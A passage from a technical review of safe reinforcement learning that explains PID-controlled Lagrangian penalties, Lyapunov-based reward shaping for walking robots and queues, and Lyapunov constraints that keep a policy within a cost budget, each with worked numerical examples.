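$$x' = m(2-\lambda), \qquad \lambda' = Kx, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad x'' + mK\,x = 0$$

where a prime marks a rate of change. This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. As long as p stays between 0 and 1, the cost swings around the budget and never settles.

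The remedy is PID control, a standard technique in engineering that combines proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Δ is the current excess over the budget. I is the running total of past excess, which may not fall below zero. ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if cost fell. The proportional term reacts at once and vanishes when the excess does. The derivative term acts while cost is still climbing towards the budget. With the proportional and integral terms, the robot's equation becomes

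$$x'' + mK_P\,x' + mK_I\,x = 0$$

and the middle term works like friction. The excess dies away, λ settles at 2 and p settles at 0.5. The final policy is now the fifty-fifty mix itself, which no fixed weight could select.

Plain Lagrangian training oscillated or overshot in most of the Safety Gym tasks that Stooke and colleagues tried. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation, and a derivative term removed overshoot in the example they show. A larger integral step also steadied the cost, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. This helps explain why Ji and colleagues warn that a high learning rate for λ causes oscillation. They also warn that a high starting value for λ makes early exploration safer but may keep the agent from completing the task.

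Later results on PID control are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from the plain method even after considerable tuning. On its car task, PID control lowered the mean cost during training from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th percentile from 64 to 83. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds an observer that estimates and cancels disturbances, and a budget that tightens gradually from the current cost. With PPO on a box-pushing task, cost was over the limit for 68% of training with the plain method, 62% with PID and 42% with the ADRC method.

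*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which a network assigns a separate weight to each state. It trains the network by regression towards target weights instead of by the usual update, and reports fewer violations during training than with plain and PID versions of SAC.

### The case for a fixed penalty

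A fixed penalty does not oscillate and has no feedback loop to tune. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that Lagrangian methods were sensitive to the learning rate of the multiplier λ. The paper's own method, USL, uses a fixed penalty factor, and its learning curves were almost identical across different values of that factor once the values were large enough.

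The problem in the delivery example is that the penalty applies to every unit of cost, including the units the budget allows. If the designer could penalize only mean cost above 1.5, any weight above 2 would make the fifty-fifty mix optimal. But an ordinary reward cannot do this, because the mean cannot be determined from a single step. The agent can know how much cost it has incurred so far, and a designer can add that number to the state.

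In 2024 Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, used such a memory to penalise only those episodes whose total cost exceeds the budget. In their small example, two paths earn 8 at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the budget is 4. An ordinary penalty favours the cheap path once 8 − 5λ falls below 3 − 3λ, at λ = 2.5. If only the two expensive paths incur the penalty, the switch comes at λ = 1. More importantly, they prove that every weight above a certain threshold keeps mean cost within the budget:

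$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{\text{best reward without a constraint} - \text{best reward if no episode may exceed } d}{d - \text{largest possible contribution of within-budget episodes to mean cost}}$$

For the delivery robot with a budget of 1.5, this gives (10 − 8)/(1.5 − 1) = 4. The threshold is conservative. The short route is now worth 10 − 2λ and the long route 8, so any weight above 1 is enough. The resulting policy always takes the long route, which is safe but earns 8 where the budget would allow 9. Jiang and colleagues also guard against excessive caution by lowering λ by 5% whenever all recent episodes have stayed within budget, so in practice the weight is not fixed.

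A memory that lasts across deliveries can recover the missing reward. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add to the state a running total z of cost above the allowance, from which any savings are subtracted. The reward for a step that changes the total from z to z′ becomes

$$r + \Psi(z) - \Psi(z')$$

where Ψ is zero while the total is at or below the allowance and then rises, at first gently and later in a straight line. The added terms telescope, as in the 1999 theorem. But Yu and colleagues do not reset the potential to zero at the end, so the sum is the total reward minus Ψ of the final overspend. The condition that makes potential-based shaping harmless is the one they drop in order to obtain a penalty.

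If every collision incurs the average cost, the robot gains 2 in reward for each extra unit of cost. It therefore exceeds the cost budget until the slope of Ψ reaches 2, then mixes the routes to keep the total at that level. That total does not grow with the number of deliveries, so the average cost approaches 1.5. A single unchanging reward produces this mix because the current total determines the penalty for further cost, as λ does in the Lagrangian method.

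Yu and colleagues prove that, over T steps, both the lost reward and the total violation grow no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. The average violation per step therefore shrinks towards zero. The proof covers tasks with a finite number of states and known rewards and costs, and the extra variable means that planning requires much more computation. Later costs below the limit also cancel earlier costs above it, so the total violation can be low even if the agent collides often early in training and then acts cautiously for a long time.

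## How is a Lyapunov function built into the reward, and what has it achieved?

A designer can build a Lyapunov function into the reward in two main ways, by using it as the potential in potential-based shaping or by penalising the agent whenever the function falls too slowly. The second method has a proof that the best policy settles at the goal, and humanoid robots trained with it have walked and run outdoors. But the proof does not cover a cost budget, and most of the experiments measured how well a system tracked its target, not how often it broke a limit.

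### What a Lyapunov function is

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state. Let x be the state, measured so that the goal is at x = 0, and let x′ be the state one step later. For a given policy, V must be zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and lower at x′ than at x whenever x is not the goal. If such a function exists, the system is settling, much as a marble with friction settles at the bottom of a bowl.

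This definition applies to one particular policy. A control Lyapunov function (CLF) describes what the system itself can do. It requires only that in every state some available action u lowers V by at least a fixed fraction κ:

$$\min_{u}\; V(x') - V(x) \;\le\; -\kappa\, V(x), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1$$

With κ = 0.2, the right actions can cut V by 20% at every step, leaving about 11% of its initial value after ten steps. The theory usually also requires V to lie between two multiples of the squared distance to the goal, c₁‖x‖² and c₂‖x‖², so that a small V always means the system is close to the goal.

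Distance alone often fails the test. Suppose a cart's position p changes by its velocity v at each step, and the motor can set the next velocity freely. If p = 1 and v = 1, the cart will be at 2 on the next step whatever the motor does, so the squared distance p² has to rise from 1 to 4. A function that includes velocity avoids the problem:

$$V = (p+v)^2 + v^2$$

V starts at 5. If the motor reverses the velocity to −1, V falls to (2 − 1)² + 1 = 2, even though the cart is now further from its goal. Setting the next velocity to minus half the next position always cuts V by at least half, so V is a CLF with κ = 0.5. Finding such a function requires knowing how the system moves, which is the main drawback of the methods below.

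### Using it as a potential

The simplest method sets the potential Φ to −V. Each step then earns an extra reward of

$$V(s) - \gamma V(s')$$

possibly multiplied by a weight. Kushwaha and Biron trace this approach to Dong, Tang and Yuan, who in 2020 tested Lyapunov-based shaping with PPO and with DQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values, on standard simulated control tasks. Like all potential-based shaping, it can only affect how fast the agent learns.

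The shaping reward can be positive even when the agent makes no progress toward the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still in a state where V = 100 earns 100 − 99 = +1 on every step. Moving slightly away from the goal, to V = 101, still earns +0.01. If a crash ends the episode, the agent receives the full 100 at once, because the potential must be zero in every terminal state.

None of this changes the ranking of complete policies. An agent that stands still forever collects a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the same as it would collect by jumping straight to the goal. But until its critic estimates these totals accurately, the immediate reward for crashing may mislead the agent.

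Leaving out γ, so that the extra reward is V(s) − V(s′), removes the payment for standing still. The terms then no longer cancel in a discounted task. Over an endless episode with bounded V they add up to

$$V(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, V(s_{t+1})$$

The second part is a penalty for every step spent away from the goal, and it can change which policy is best. That may be an advantage for a designer who wants stability.

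Yu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Self-adaptive LSAC-PID Approach based on Lyapunov Reward Shaping for Mobile Robots*, avoid having to design V at all. Their agent, a version of SAC called LSAC, tunes the PID controllers of a line-following robot, and they take the negative of the reward itself as the Lyapunov function. With a weight w, the shaped reward is

$$R_t + w\left(R_t - \frac{R_{t-1}}{\gamma}\right)$$

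so the agent earns more when its reward is improving. They report faster convergence and better stability than with plain SAC in simulation, and good control on a real robot.

Dong, Tang and Yuan's theoretical argument is weaker because it assumes that the agent maximises each immediate reward, whereas a reinforcement learner maximises the whole return. The car in Mountain Car has to back away from the goal to build momentum, so if its reward were minus its distance to the goal, the best policy would have to let the reward fall first. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) make a similar objection in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that Dong, Tang and Yuan apply Lyapunov ideas to arbitrary rewards without a true control Lyapunov function.

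### Penalising a slow decrease

The second method charges the agent for being away from the goal and for approaching it too slowly. Its cost per step is

$$\ell = \beta V(x) + \rho \max\big(0,\; V(x') - V(x) + \kappa V(x)\big)$$

and the reward is the negative of this. Here β and ρ are weights chosen by the designer (ρ is no longer the cost rate). The second term is zero if V falls by at least the fraction κ, and otherwise grows with the shortfall.

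With V = x², κ = 0.2 and ρ = 5, a system at x = 1 avoids the penalty only if V falls to 0.8 or below, which means moving to within about 0.894 of the origin. The table compares this decrease penalty with the potential-based reward for the same moves, using γ = 0.99.

| Next position | V there | Decrease penalty | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | +0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.05 | +0.20 |
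| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.01 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 2.05 | −0.20 |

Standing still now incurs a penalty of 1 on every step, in addition to β. The penalties for retreating and later returning do not cancel, so this method can change the best policy. Moving faster than the required rate does not reduce the penalty further, but it lowers the βV penalty on later steps.

Li, Olkin and colleagues (2025) included the second term in *CLF-RL* because rewards for following a reference motion normally depend only on the current error. Two states with equal error then get the same reward, even if the robot is recovering in one and about to fall in the other.

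### What the stability theorem guarantees

Olkin, Compton and Ames prove that the best policy for this cost brings the system to the goal exponentially fast. They assume that V is a CLF, with a controller that achieves the rate κ throughout some region around the goal. They also assume that J\*(x), the lowest discounted total cost achievable from x, is finite and continuous, and that some policy achieves it.

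The proof in discrete time takes three steps.

1. The current step alone costs at least βV(x), so J\*(x) is at least that much.
2. The CLF controller never incurs the decrease penalty, and under it V shrinks by the factor 1 − κ or more at each step. Its total cost is therefore at most a geometric series, and the best policy cannot cost more:

$$\beta V(x) \;\le\; J^*(x) \;\le\; \frac{\beta V(x)}{1-\gamma(1-\kappa)}$$

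3. J\*(x) equals the cost of the current step plus γJ\*(x′). By the upper bound, the current cost is at least (1 − γ(1 − κ)) J\*(x). Subtracting it and dividing by γ leaves

$$J^*(x') \;\le\; (1-\kappa)\,J^*(x)$$

J\* is therefore a Lyapunov function for the best policy. Combining the bounds shows what happens to V itself after k steps:

$$V(x_k) \;\le\; \frac{(1-\kappa)^k}{1-\gamma(1-\kappa)}\; V(x_0)$$

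With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.2, the bound on V after k steps is 4.81 × 0.8ᵏ times its starting value. After one step, the bound allows V to be 3.8 times its starting value. For V = x² and a start at distance 1, it guarantees a distance below 1 only from the eighth step, and about 0.24 after 20 steps. The best policy lowers J\* at every step, but it may raise V for a while if that gives a better result later. Olkin, Compton and Ames consider this freedom an advantage over a controller that must lower V at every step.

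The weight ρ does not appear in any of these bounds. The proof uses only two facts about the decrease penalty, that it is never negative and that the CLF controller never incurs it, so the proof also holds with ρ = 0. The theorem therefore explains why penalizing V leads to a stable policy, but only experiments can show whether the decrease penalty helps.

Its conditions are also demanding. V must be a true CLF for the real system, the policy must be exactly optimal, and the system must start close enough to the goal that it never leaves the region where V is valid. Olkin, Compton and Ames relax the optimality condition. If the learned policy's actions always stay within a fixed distance of the optimal ones, the system still approaches the goal but may stop short of it by a distance that depends on the size of the error. Bounded disturbances have the same effect.

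To keep the numbers manageable in practice, CLF-RL modifies the reward above by replacing −βV with β exp(−V/σ²), capping the decrease penalty, and adding a small effort penalty. The exponential is nearly flat far from the goal. At V = 3σ² it has dropped to 5% of its maximum, so a robot further out gains little from this term by moving closer. A second theorem covers this version, but guarantees a slower rate over a smaller region. Without the effort penalty, and with γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.2, the theorem's condition holds only where V stays below about 3σ². With γ = 0.9, the limit is about σ².

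As a check, Olkin, Compton and Ames trained a PPO agent to bring a point mass to rest at a target, and its paths from 2,000 starting states satisfied the bound. They also trained a humanoid to walk, but the theorem does not strictly apply to walking, because the robot settles into a repeating cycle instead of a single state and its velocity jumps each time a foot hits the ground. They list both issues as open problems, along with the random actions that PPO takes in training and the limits of what a neural network can represent.

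*Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues, adds a control Lyapunov function (CLF) to the learning objective. According to Kushwaha and Biron, the paper shows that small discount factors then produce stabilising controllers, and it reports tests on a cart-pole (a cart balancing an upright pole) and a four-legged robot.

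This reverses the usual advice that an agent should look far ahead. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away has a weight of only 0.001, so an agent could hardly learn a long manoeuvre from it. If the objective already reflects whether V is falling, the agent doesn't need to look as far ahead, and learning is easier over a short horizon. Olkin, Compton and Ames point out that the 2022 result guarantees only that the system eventually reaches its goal, not how fast, and that the method fine-tunes existing controllers instead of training new ones.

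De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues (2023), in *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the requirements engineers usually write down, such as how quickly a system must settle and how much error may remain. They choose the reward so that the best policy meets these requirements. They also give a way to check whether any given policy meets them, which matters because training rarely finds the best one.

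### Walking and running robots

The main physical test of the decrease penalty is on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Li and colleagues first generate a reference walk, from a simple inverted-pendulum model or by optimising whole-body motion. They then measure the robot's errors in 21 quantities, such as the positions of its centre of mass and swinging foot, and how fast those errors change. V is a weighted sum of squares and products of these errors.

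The weights come from a model that treats each quantity as a point mass that the robot can push directly. A real humanoid cannot push its centre of mass directly, so V is not a proven CLF for the robot. The policy is trained with PPO in simulation and runs without V or the reference walk after training.

To isolate the effect of the decrease penalty, Li and colleagues trained one policy on the tracking reward alone and another on the tracking reward plus the penalty, then compared them in simulation. Both followed the commanded speed reasonably well. The policy trained with the penalty had an average speed closer to the command during steady walking, but the two responded about the same to changes in speed. This is modest evidence that the penalty helps. The result is slightly surprising because the penalty should matter most when the robot is recovering from an error.

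The other tests compare CLF-RL with a baseline that has a hand-designed reward of more than a dozen terms:

- In simulation, Li and colleagues moved the centre of mass of the torso to 50 random positions, up to 5 cm horizontally and 1 cm vertically from its normal place. Speed tracking varied less across these positions with both CLF-RL policies than with the baseline.
- They also added a simulated payload of 8 kg and raised the commanded speed to its maximum over two seconds. The CLF-RL policies again stayed closer to the command.
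- On the real robot, they loaded a backpack with 1.765 kg or 3.55 kg. The CLF-RL policy with the whole-body reference walked about as well as without the load. The baseline got worse, and with the heavier load it drifted off the course and hit a table.
- Outdoors, the same CLF-RL policy walked 0.25 miles (about 400 metres) over concrete, tiles and gentle ramps without a failure.

The backpack result is the most convincing because it comes from hardware and the difference was large enough to end a trial. But the baseline had no reference walk to follow, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of V from the effect of a good reference. The outdoor walk had no comparison policy.

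In *Chasing Stability*, Olkin, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the method to running, where both feet are off the ground for part of each stride. They trained the policy on reference gaits from 1.1 to 3.0 metres per second. Outdoors, with a separate controller steering it, the robot stayed within 0.25 metres of its target line and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its target heading once it was running steadily. On a treadmill at about 2.2 metres per second, it recovered from dodgeballs thrown at its torso and leg and from wooden planks sent towards its feet.

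The main result in that work is a 1.7-fold improvement in tracking, averaged over five seeds, from using reference motions that account for forces and masses instead of geometry alone. Both sides of the comparison used the same kind of CLF reward, so the result does not show how much V helps. Olkin, Li and colleagues show six disturbances from which the robot recovered, but give no overall success rate.

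### Keeping queues from growing without limit

Lyapunov shaping has had a clearer effect on a different kind of problem. Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, study a server that must choose which of several queues to serve as new jobs arrive. If it chooses badly, the queues can grow forever. The paper calls a policy stable if its long-run average cost, usually the number of waiting jobs, is finite. The agent minimises this cost and has no budget to keep it under.

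Minimising queue length is not enough in practice, even though any optimal policy is stable, because the signal from each action is too noisy. A queue may grow even when the agent is right to serve it, because a new job arrives at that moment, and serving an empty queue may appear to do no harm. As the queues grow, the agent also reaches states far outside its experience, where its neural network's estimates are poor.

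STOP adds the change in a Lyapunov function, such as the sum of the squared queue lengths, to the cost. Suppose a single queue holds ten jobs. If it shrinks to nine, the ordinary cost is 9, and if it grows to eleven, the cost is 11. With the added term, these costs become 9 + (81 − 100) = −10 and 11 + (121 − 100) = 32. The difference between them rises from 2 to 42, and it is larger for longer queues.

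The change in V needs no discount factor here because the objective is the average cost over an endless run. Pavse and colleagues prove that the 1999 invariance theorem extends to this setting, even when V has no upper limit, provided every optimal policy keeps the expected V bounded.

The tests used a version of PPO designed for average costs. In a two-queue task, about 40% of the unshaped agent's actions served an empty queue, while the shaped agent soon stopped doing this. After 100,000 steps, the shaped agent had 20 or fewer jobs waiting in total with a probability of 0.95, while the unshaped agent always had more than 20.

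Plain PPO was unstable in all six queueing tasks. In four of them, STOP beat or closely matched MaxWeight, a standard scheduling algorithm that is given part of the system's dynamics in advance. Every method failed under the heaviest load. The full method also compresses large queue lengths before they enter the network. Compression alone did not stabilise the system, and the Lyapunov term alone did much worse than the two together.

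The choice of V also mattered. Pavse and colleagues built V from queue lengths raised to powers from 1 to 5. The cube did reasonably well in every task, while the fifth power worked in only some, probably because very large costs make learning erratic. With the first power, they had to replace the original cost c with −1/(c + 1) because c otherwise outweighed the Lyapunov term. That replacement goes beyond shaping, so the proof that the agent is solving the original problem no longer applies.

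Unlike the humanoid trials, this experiment has no separate training phase. The agent starts with a random policy and never resets, and all its costs count, so a method that becomes stable early prevents harm during learning. But stability requires only a finite average, so a policy that keeps a thousand jobs waiting forever is stable. Pavse and colleagues distinguish stability from safety in the sense of a limit on states or costs.

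### Why a falling V does not keep a robot out of danger

Speed tracking, recovery from a push and queue length are useful measures, but they don't show how often constraints were violated. The CLF-RL reward penalizes exceeding joint limits, but Li and colleagues report how closely the robot followed its commanded speed, not how often a joint exceeded its limit. They also don't count falls during training, which took place in simulation.

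A policy can meet the Lyapunov condition and still violate a constraint on every run. Suppose a robot starts 4 metres from its goal, V is the squared distance to the goal, and a round flower bed with a radius of 0.5 metres lies halfway along the straight path. If the robot follows that path and cuts V by exactly 20% per step, its distances from the goal in metres are 3.58, 3.20, 2.86, 2.56, 2.29, 2.05, 1.83, 1.64 and so on. It incurs no decrease penalty, even though the four positions from 2.29 to 1.64 are inside the flower bed, which spans 1.5 to 2.5 metres from the goal.

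The penalty even discourages the detour. If the robot steps sideways and stays 2.56 metres from the goal, V stays at 6.55. With κ = 0.2 and ρ = 5, that step incurs a penalty of 6.55, while driving into the flower bed incurs none.

A designer can make the Lyapunov function V larger near anything the robot should avoid, rather than setting it to the distance to the goal. Ugurlu, Redder and Kayacan (2025) took a similar approach in *Lyapunov-Inspired Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robot Navigation in Obstacle Environments*, using a Lyapunov function that discourages fast movement towards obstacles. In simulation, their agents completed more missions than the baselines and flew closer to the target speed. A real quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) slowed down near obstacles and kept further away from them than the baseline did, but took longer to finish.

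This experiment comes closer to measuring safety than the others described here. It also supports Westenbroek and colleagues' point about foresight. The agents could use a smaller discount factor because the reward penalises what happens to the Lyapunov function in a single step.

However, raising V around an obstacle can stop it being a CLF. Suppose the designer adds 30 to V everywhere within 1 metre of the centre of the flower bed, and the robot can move at most 0.5 metres per step. A robot 3.1 metres from the goal, directly in front of the raised area, would have to move about 0.86 metres in one step to lower V by 20% without entering that area. It can't move that far, so the CLF condition fails. The stability theorem then no longer applies, and the robot may still find its way round but isn't guaranteed to.

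The alternative is to keep V unchanged and subtract a separate penalty for entering the flower bed, but this brings back the problem of choosing a weight. *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (2022) notes that if the collision penalty is too large, a robot tends to learn to stay where it started, since that is always safe. Kushwaha and Biron describe the safety that Lyapunov shaping provides as usually soft, meaning that violations may still occur and the results depend on the weights. Barrier functions are a more natural tool for keeping a robot out of a forbidden area because they mark the edge of a safe region instead of the way to a goal.

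*Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and colleagues, 2021) limits cost with an explicit constraint that allows for errors in the model of the environment. The Lyapunov-based shaping is separate and is meant to improve stability and convergence. A Lyapunov function V can also be built from expected cost instead of distance to a goal, so that the condition on V limits the cost directly.

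## How do Lyapunov constraints limit cost at every policy update?

A Lyapunov constraint turns a cost budget for the whole episode into a condition that a new policy must meet in each state. If the agent starts within budget and every update meets the condition exactly, every policy during training stays within budget. Chow and colleagues proved this in 2018 for tasks with a known model. The Lagrangian method does not guarantee this. With neural networks, the Lyapunov condition holds only approximately, and agents trained this way have exceeded their budgets in several experiments.

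### Turning a total budget into a condition at each state

Here the Lyapunov function measures expected future cost, and papers usually write it as L. The method starts from a baseline policy π_B that is already within the budget d. L adds up the cost that the baseline expects from state s until the episode ends at step T, plus an auxiliary cost ε for each step:

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(c(s_t) + \varepsilon(s_t)\big)\;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

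The auxiliary cost (unrelated to the ε in CPO's bound) is an invented charge of zero or more, added to the cost and not to the reward. A new policy π must then satisfy, in every state,

$$c(s) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[L(s')\big] \le L(s)$$

where s′ is the next state. L(s) works like the money left for the rest of a trip. What the agent spends now, plus what it sets aside for the journey from the next state, must not exceed what it has.

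Applying the condition repeatedly limits the total. At the start, the first step's cost plus the expected L at the second state is at most L(s₀). The condition also holds at the second state, so L there can be replaced by the second step's cost plus the expected L at the third:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(s_0) + c(s_1) + L(s_2)\big] \le L(s_0)$$

Continuing to the end of the episode, where L is zero, leaves only real costs:

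$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t)\Big] \le L(s_0) \le d$$

The last inequality holds because the designer chooses ε to keep L(s₀) within the budget. As with any CMDP constraint, this limits only the average cost.

Without the auxiliary cost ε, L would be the baseline's expected cost, and the agent could never choose anything that raised expected cost in any state. A positive ε lets the agent use the part of the budget that the baseline does not.

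### Sharing out the unused budget

The simplest choice is the same ε at every step, found by dividing the unused budget by the baseline's mean episode length:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{d - \text{expected cost of the baseline}}{\text{mean episode length of the baseline}}$$

With a budget of 5, a current cost of 2 and a mean length of 30 steps, ε is (5 − 2)/30 = 0.1, and L(s₀) is 2 + 30 × 0.1 = 5, which equals the budget.

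To apply the condition, compare the new policy with the baseline for one step, after which the baseline takes over again. Let ΔC be the resulting change in expected future cost and ΔT the change in the expected number of remaining steps. The condition becomes

$$\Delta C + \varepsilon\,\Delta T \le \varepsilon$$

Each step may add up to 0.1 to expected cost if the episode's length does not change. A choice that shortens the episode by two steps may add up to 0.3, while one that lengthens it by half a step may add only up to 0.05. Because of this adjustment, the bound still holds when the new policy's episodes are longer than the baseline's.

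The delivery robot example shows how conservative the constant ε can be. The robot's budget is 1.5, and its baseline always takes the long route, at a mean cost of 1. Suppose both routes take five steps and the robot chooses between them only at the depot, so ε is 0.5/5 = 0.1. The short route costs 1 more on average, so the first update can assign it at most 10% of deliveries. This raises the mean cost to 1.1 and lowers ε to 0.08, so the next update can raise the share to 18%. After ten updates, the share is about 45%. It approaches the best mix, 50%, without exceeding it, whereas the Lagrangian method's cost repeatedly rose above the budget and fell below it. The start is slow because four fifths of the allowance is reserved for steps at which the robot has no decision to make.

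Chow and colleagues also let ε vary between states and use linear programming to maximise its total. The solution gives the whole allowance to the state that the baseline visits least. If it does so once in ten episodes, that state's allowance in the example above is 3/0.1 = 30. The new policy then has great freedom in that state but cannot freely steer towards it, because L is high there. The paper's neural-network algorithms use a constant ε.

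### Safe policy iteration

Safe policy iteration repeats three steps:

1. Compute L for the current policy.
2. In each state, find the action probabilities that promise the most reward among those that meet the condition.
3. Make the result the new baseline.

Chow and colleagues prove that if the first policy is within budget, all later ones are too. They also prove that the expected reward from any state never falls. The current policy always meets its own condition, so the best permitted choice is at least as good. The policies converge when small extra terms are added to make each solution unique.

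The method may not converge to the best policy, however. If the current policy already uses the whole cost budget, ε is zero, and no state's cost can increase, even if a decrease elsewhere would offset it. The method may therefore be unable to reach a better policy that raises cost in one state and lowers it in another.

Their optimality theorem excludes this case by assuming that the baseline is close to the best policy. The distance between two policies in a state is the share of probability that would have to move from some actions to others to turn one into the other. Among other things, the theorem requires that in every state

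$$\text{distance} \;\le\; \frac{d - \text{expected cost of the baseline}}{2\,\bar{T}^2 c_{\max}}$$

where T̄ is the longest possible episode and c_max the highest cost of one step. With 3 units of unused budget, episodes of at most 50 steps and a maximum cost of 1, the limit is 0.0006. The baseline would have to match the best policy to within 0.06% of probability everywhere. Two deterministic policies that choose different actions in even one state are at distance 1, so few practical baselines could qualify. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to check and that their algorithms have no optimality guarantee, though they often found near-optimal policies. The guarantee of staying within budget does not need this assumption.

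### Results in a grid world

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. An agent had to cross the grid to a goal on the far side, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. Each move lowered the reward by 1, reaching the goal added 1,000 to the reward, and each step on an obstacle added 1 to the cost. The usual cost budget was 5, with obstacles on 30% of the squares. Each result was averaged over 20 trials.

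When the algorithms had access to the model, safe policy iteration stayed within budget and performed well at every obstacle density from 0 to 50%. Simpler methods that replace the budget with a stricter rule were also safe, but barely improved on the conservative starting policy. One such rule divides the budget equally among the 200 steps, allowing an expected cost of only 0.025 per step. Lagrangian policies were near-optimal at most densities but began to exceed the budget as obstacles became denser.

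If the model is known, a single large linear program can also compute the exact optimum. On a grid of 3,600 states, this took over 9,500 seconds, while safe policy iteration took about 1,500 (60 rounds of 25 seconds). Safe policy iteration can also be adapted to learn from experience, which is a stronger reason to prefer it than its speed.

For learning, Chow and colleagues trained separate networks to estimate reward, future cost and remaining steps. They ran two algorithms, SDQN and SDPI, with budgets of 1 and 5. The agent saw either its own position or an image of the whole grid. Once either algorithm found a policy within budget, all its later policies stayed within budget, while Lagrangian runs were more likely to violate the constraint during training. They chose the Lagrangian penalty weight for the main comparison by extensive search, and a version that learned the weight did no better.

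The qualifier "once either algorithm had found" matters because Chow and colleagues began these runs from a randomised policy to make the task harder, so the theorem's first assumption did not hold. The experiment supports the claim that the updates preserve safety, but not the claim that training was safe from the start.

### Extending the method to continuous actions

A robot's motors accept any speed in a range, so it is impossible to list the actions and solve a small linear program in each state. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, offer two ways round this. Both use discounted cost, for which the constant allowance is

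$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(d - \text{expected cost of the baseline})$$

With γ = 0.99 and 3 units of unused budget, each step may add 0.03.

The first way projects the policy's parameters. The algorithm treats the effect of a small parameter change on expected cost as a straight line, averages that effect over the states it has sampled, and finds the best update within the limit. If θ stands for the new parameters, θ_B for the old ones and g for the average effect, the constraint is

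$$\text{expected cost of the baseline} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,(\theta - \theta_B)\cdot g \;\le\; d$$

Achiam and colleagues had already used this constraint in CPO. CPO adds a line search, which shortens a proposed step until it passes the algorithm's checks, and a recovery rule, which lowers cost alone whenever the policy is over budget. The two approaches therefore produce nearly the same algorithm. An advantage of the Lyapunov version is that it also works with DDPG, so it can reuse old experience.

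The second way projects the action. The policy network proposes an action a, and a final layer moves it just far enough to meet the condition in the current state. This layer acts as a safety filter, with a learned estimate of future cost as its test. Let a_B be the baseline's action and g now the rate at which expected future cost changes with the action, measured at a_B. With a single constraint, the correction has a closed form:

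$$a_{\text{safe}} = a - \nu g, \qquad \nu = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g\cdot(a - a_B) - \varepsilon}{g\cdot g}\right)$$

Suppose the baseline drives at 0.5 metres per second, the network proposes 1.0, each extra metre per second adds 0.4 to expected cost, and ε is 0.1. The proposal would add 0.2, which is 0.1 more than ε allows. So ν is 0.1/0.16 = 0.625, and the layer reduces the speed by 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25. At the resulting 0.75 metres per second, the added cost is exactly 0.1. The layer would leave a proposal of 0.7 unchanged. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues), the later conference version, adds a setting that first mixes the proposal with the baseline's action for extra caution.

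### Results on simulated and real robots

The simulated tests used four tasks and ten random seeds. In one task, a two-legged "half-cheetah" was supposed to run without exceeding a speed limit. In another, a robot was supposed to collect apples and avoid bombs. Some of the budgets were generous. For example, the half-cheetah could exceed its limit on 50 of 200 steps.

Chow and colleagues report that the Lyapunov methods soon brought cost below the limit and kept it stable there, while Lagrangian runs hovered around the limit. Methods that projected actions often learned faster and violated the constraint less than those that projected parameters. The DDPG versions learned faster than the PPO versions but controlled cost less well, even though their cost limit was twice as high in the two collecting tasks. The comparison with CPO is indirect because they substituted their own PPO version with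 parameter projection, which has no line search.

The results were worse in simulated navigation, where a wheeled robot had to reach a goal it could not see, using a laser scanner to detect obstacles. Its cost was the total energy of its collisions, with a budget of 100, so it could brush against a wall but not hit it hard. All the methods, including the Lyapunov ones, settled above the budget. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, randomness in the task and a budget that may have been too strict. The Lyapunov agents still completed more trips than the others before their allowed collision energy ran out, and they kept that advantage in a larger building with more distant goals.

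They then tested one of the action-projection policies on a real Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kg and can reach 7 km/h. It drove 500 metres through an office, including narrow corridors, and avoided people who crossed its path. It sometimes stopped when it could not find a clear way through. Unlike in simulation, it also wobbled, probably because its wheels slipped. The test is encouraging evidence that the policy transfers to a real building, but it provides little evidence about safety during training, which took place in simulation. They also ran no other policy on the same course for comparison.

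### Why the guarantee does not carry over to neural networks

The proof requires a safe first policy and an exact check in every state. Practical versions depart from these requirements in several ways. Small numerical examples, again with a budget of 5, a baseline cost of 2 and episodes of 30 steps, show how much each departure can matter.

If the first policy is unsafe, with a cost of 8 instead of 2, the formula gives ε = −0.1. The new policy would then have to improve on the old one in every state, which may be impossible. The policy that minimises cost is one safe baseline, but an agent without prior knowledge has to find it by trial and error.

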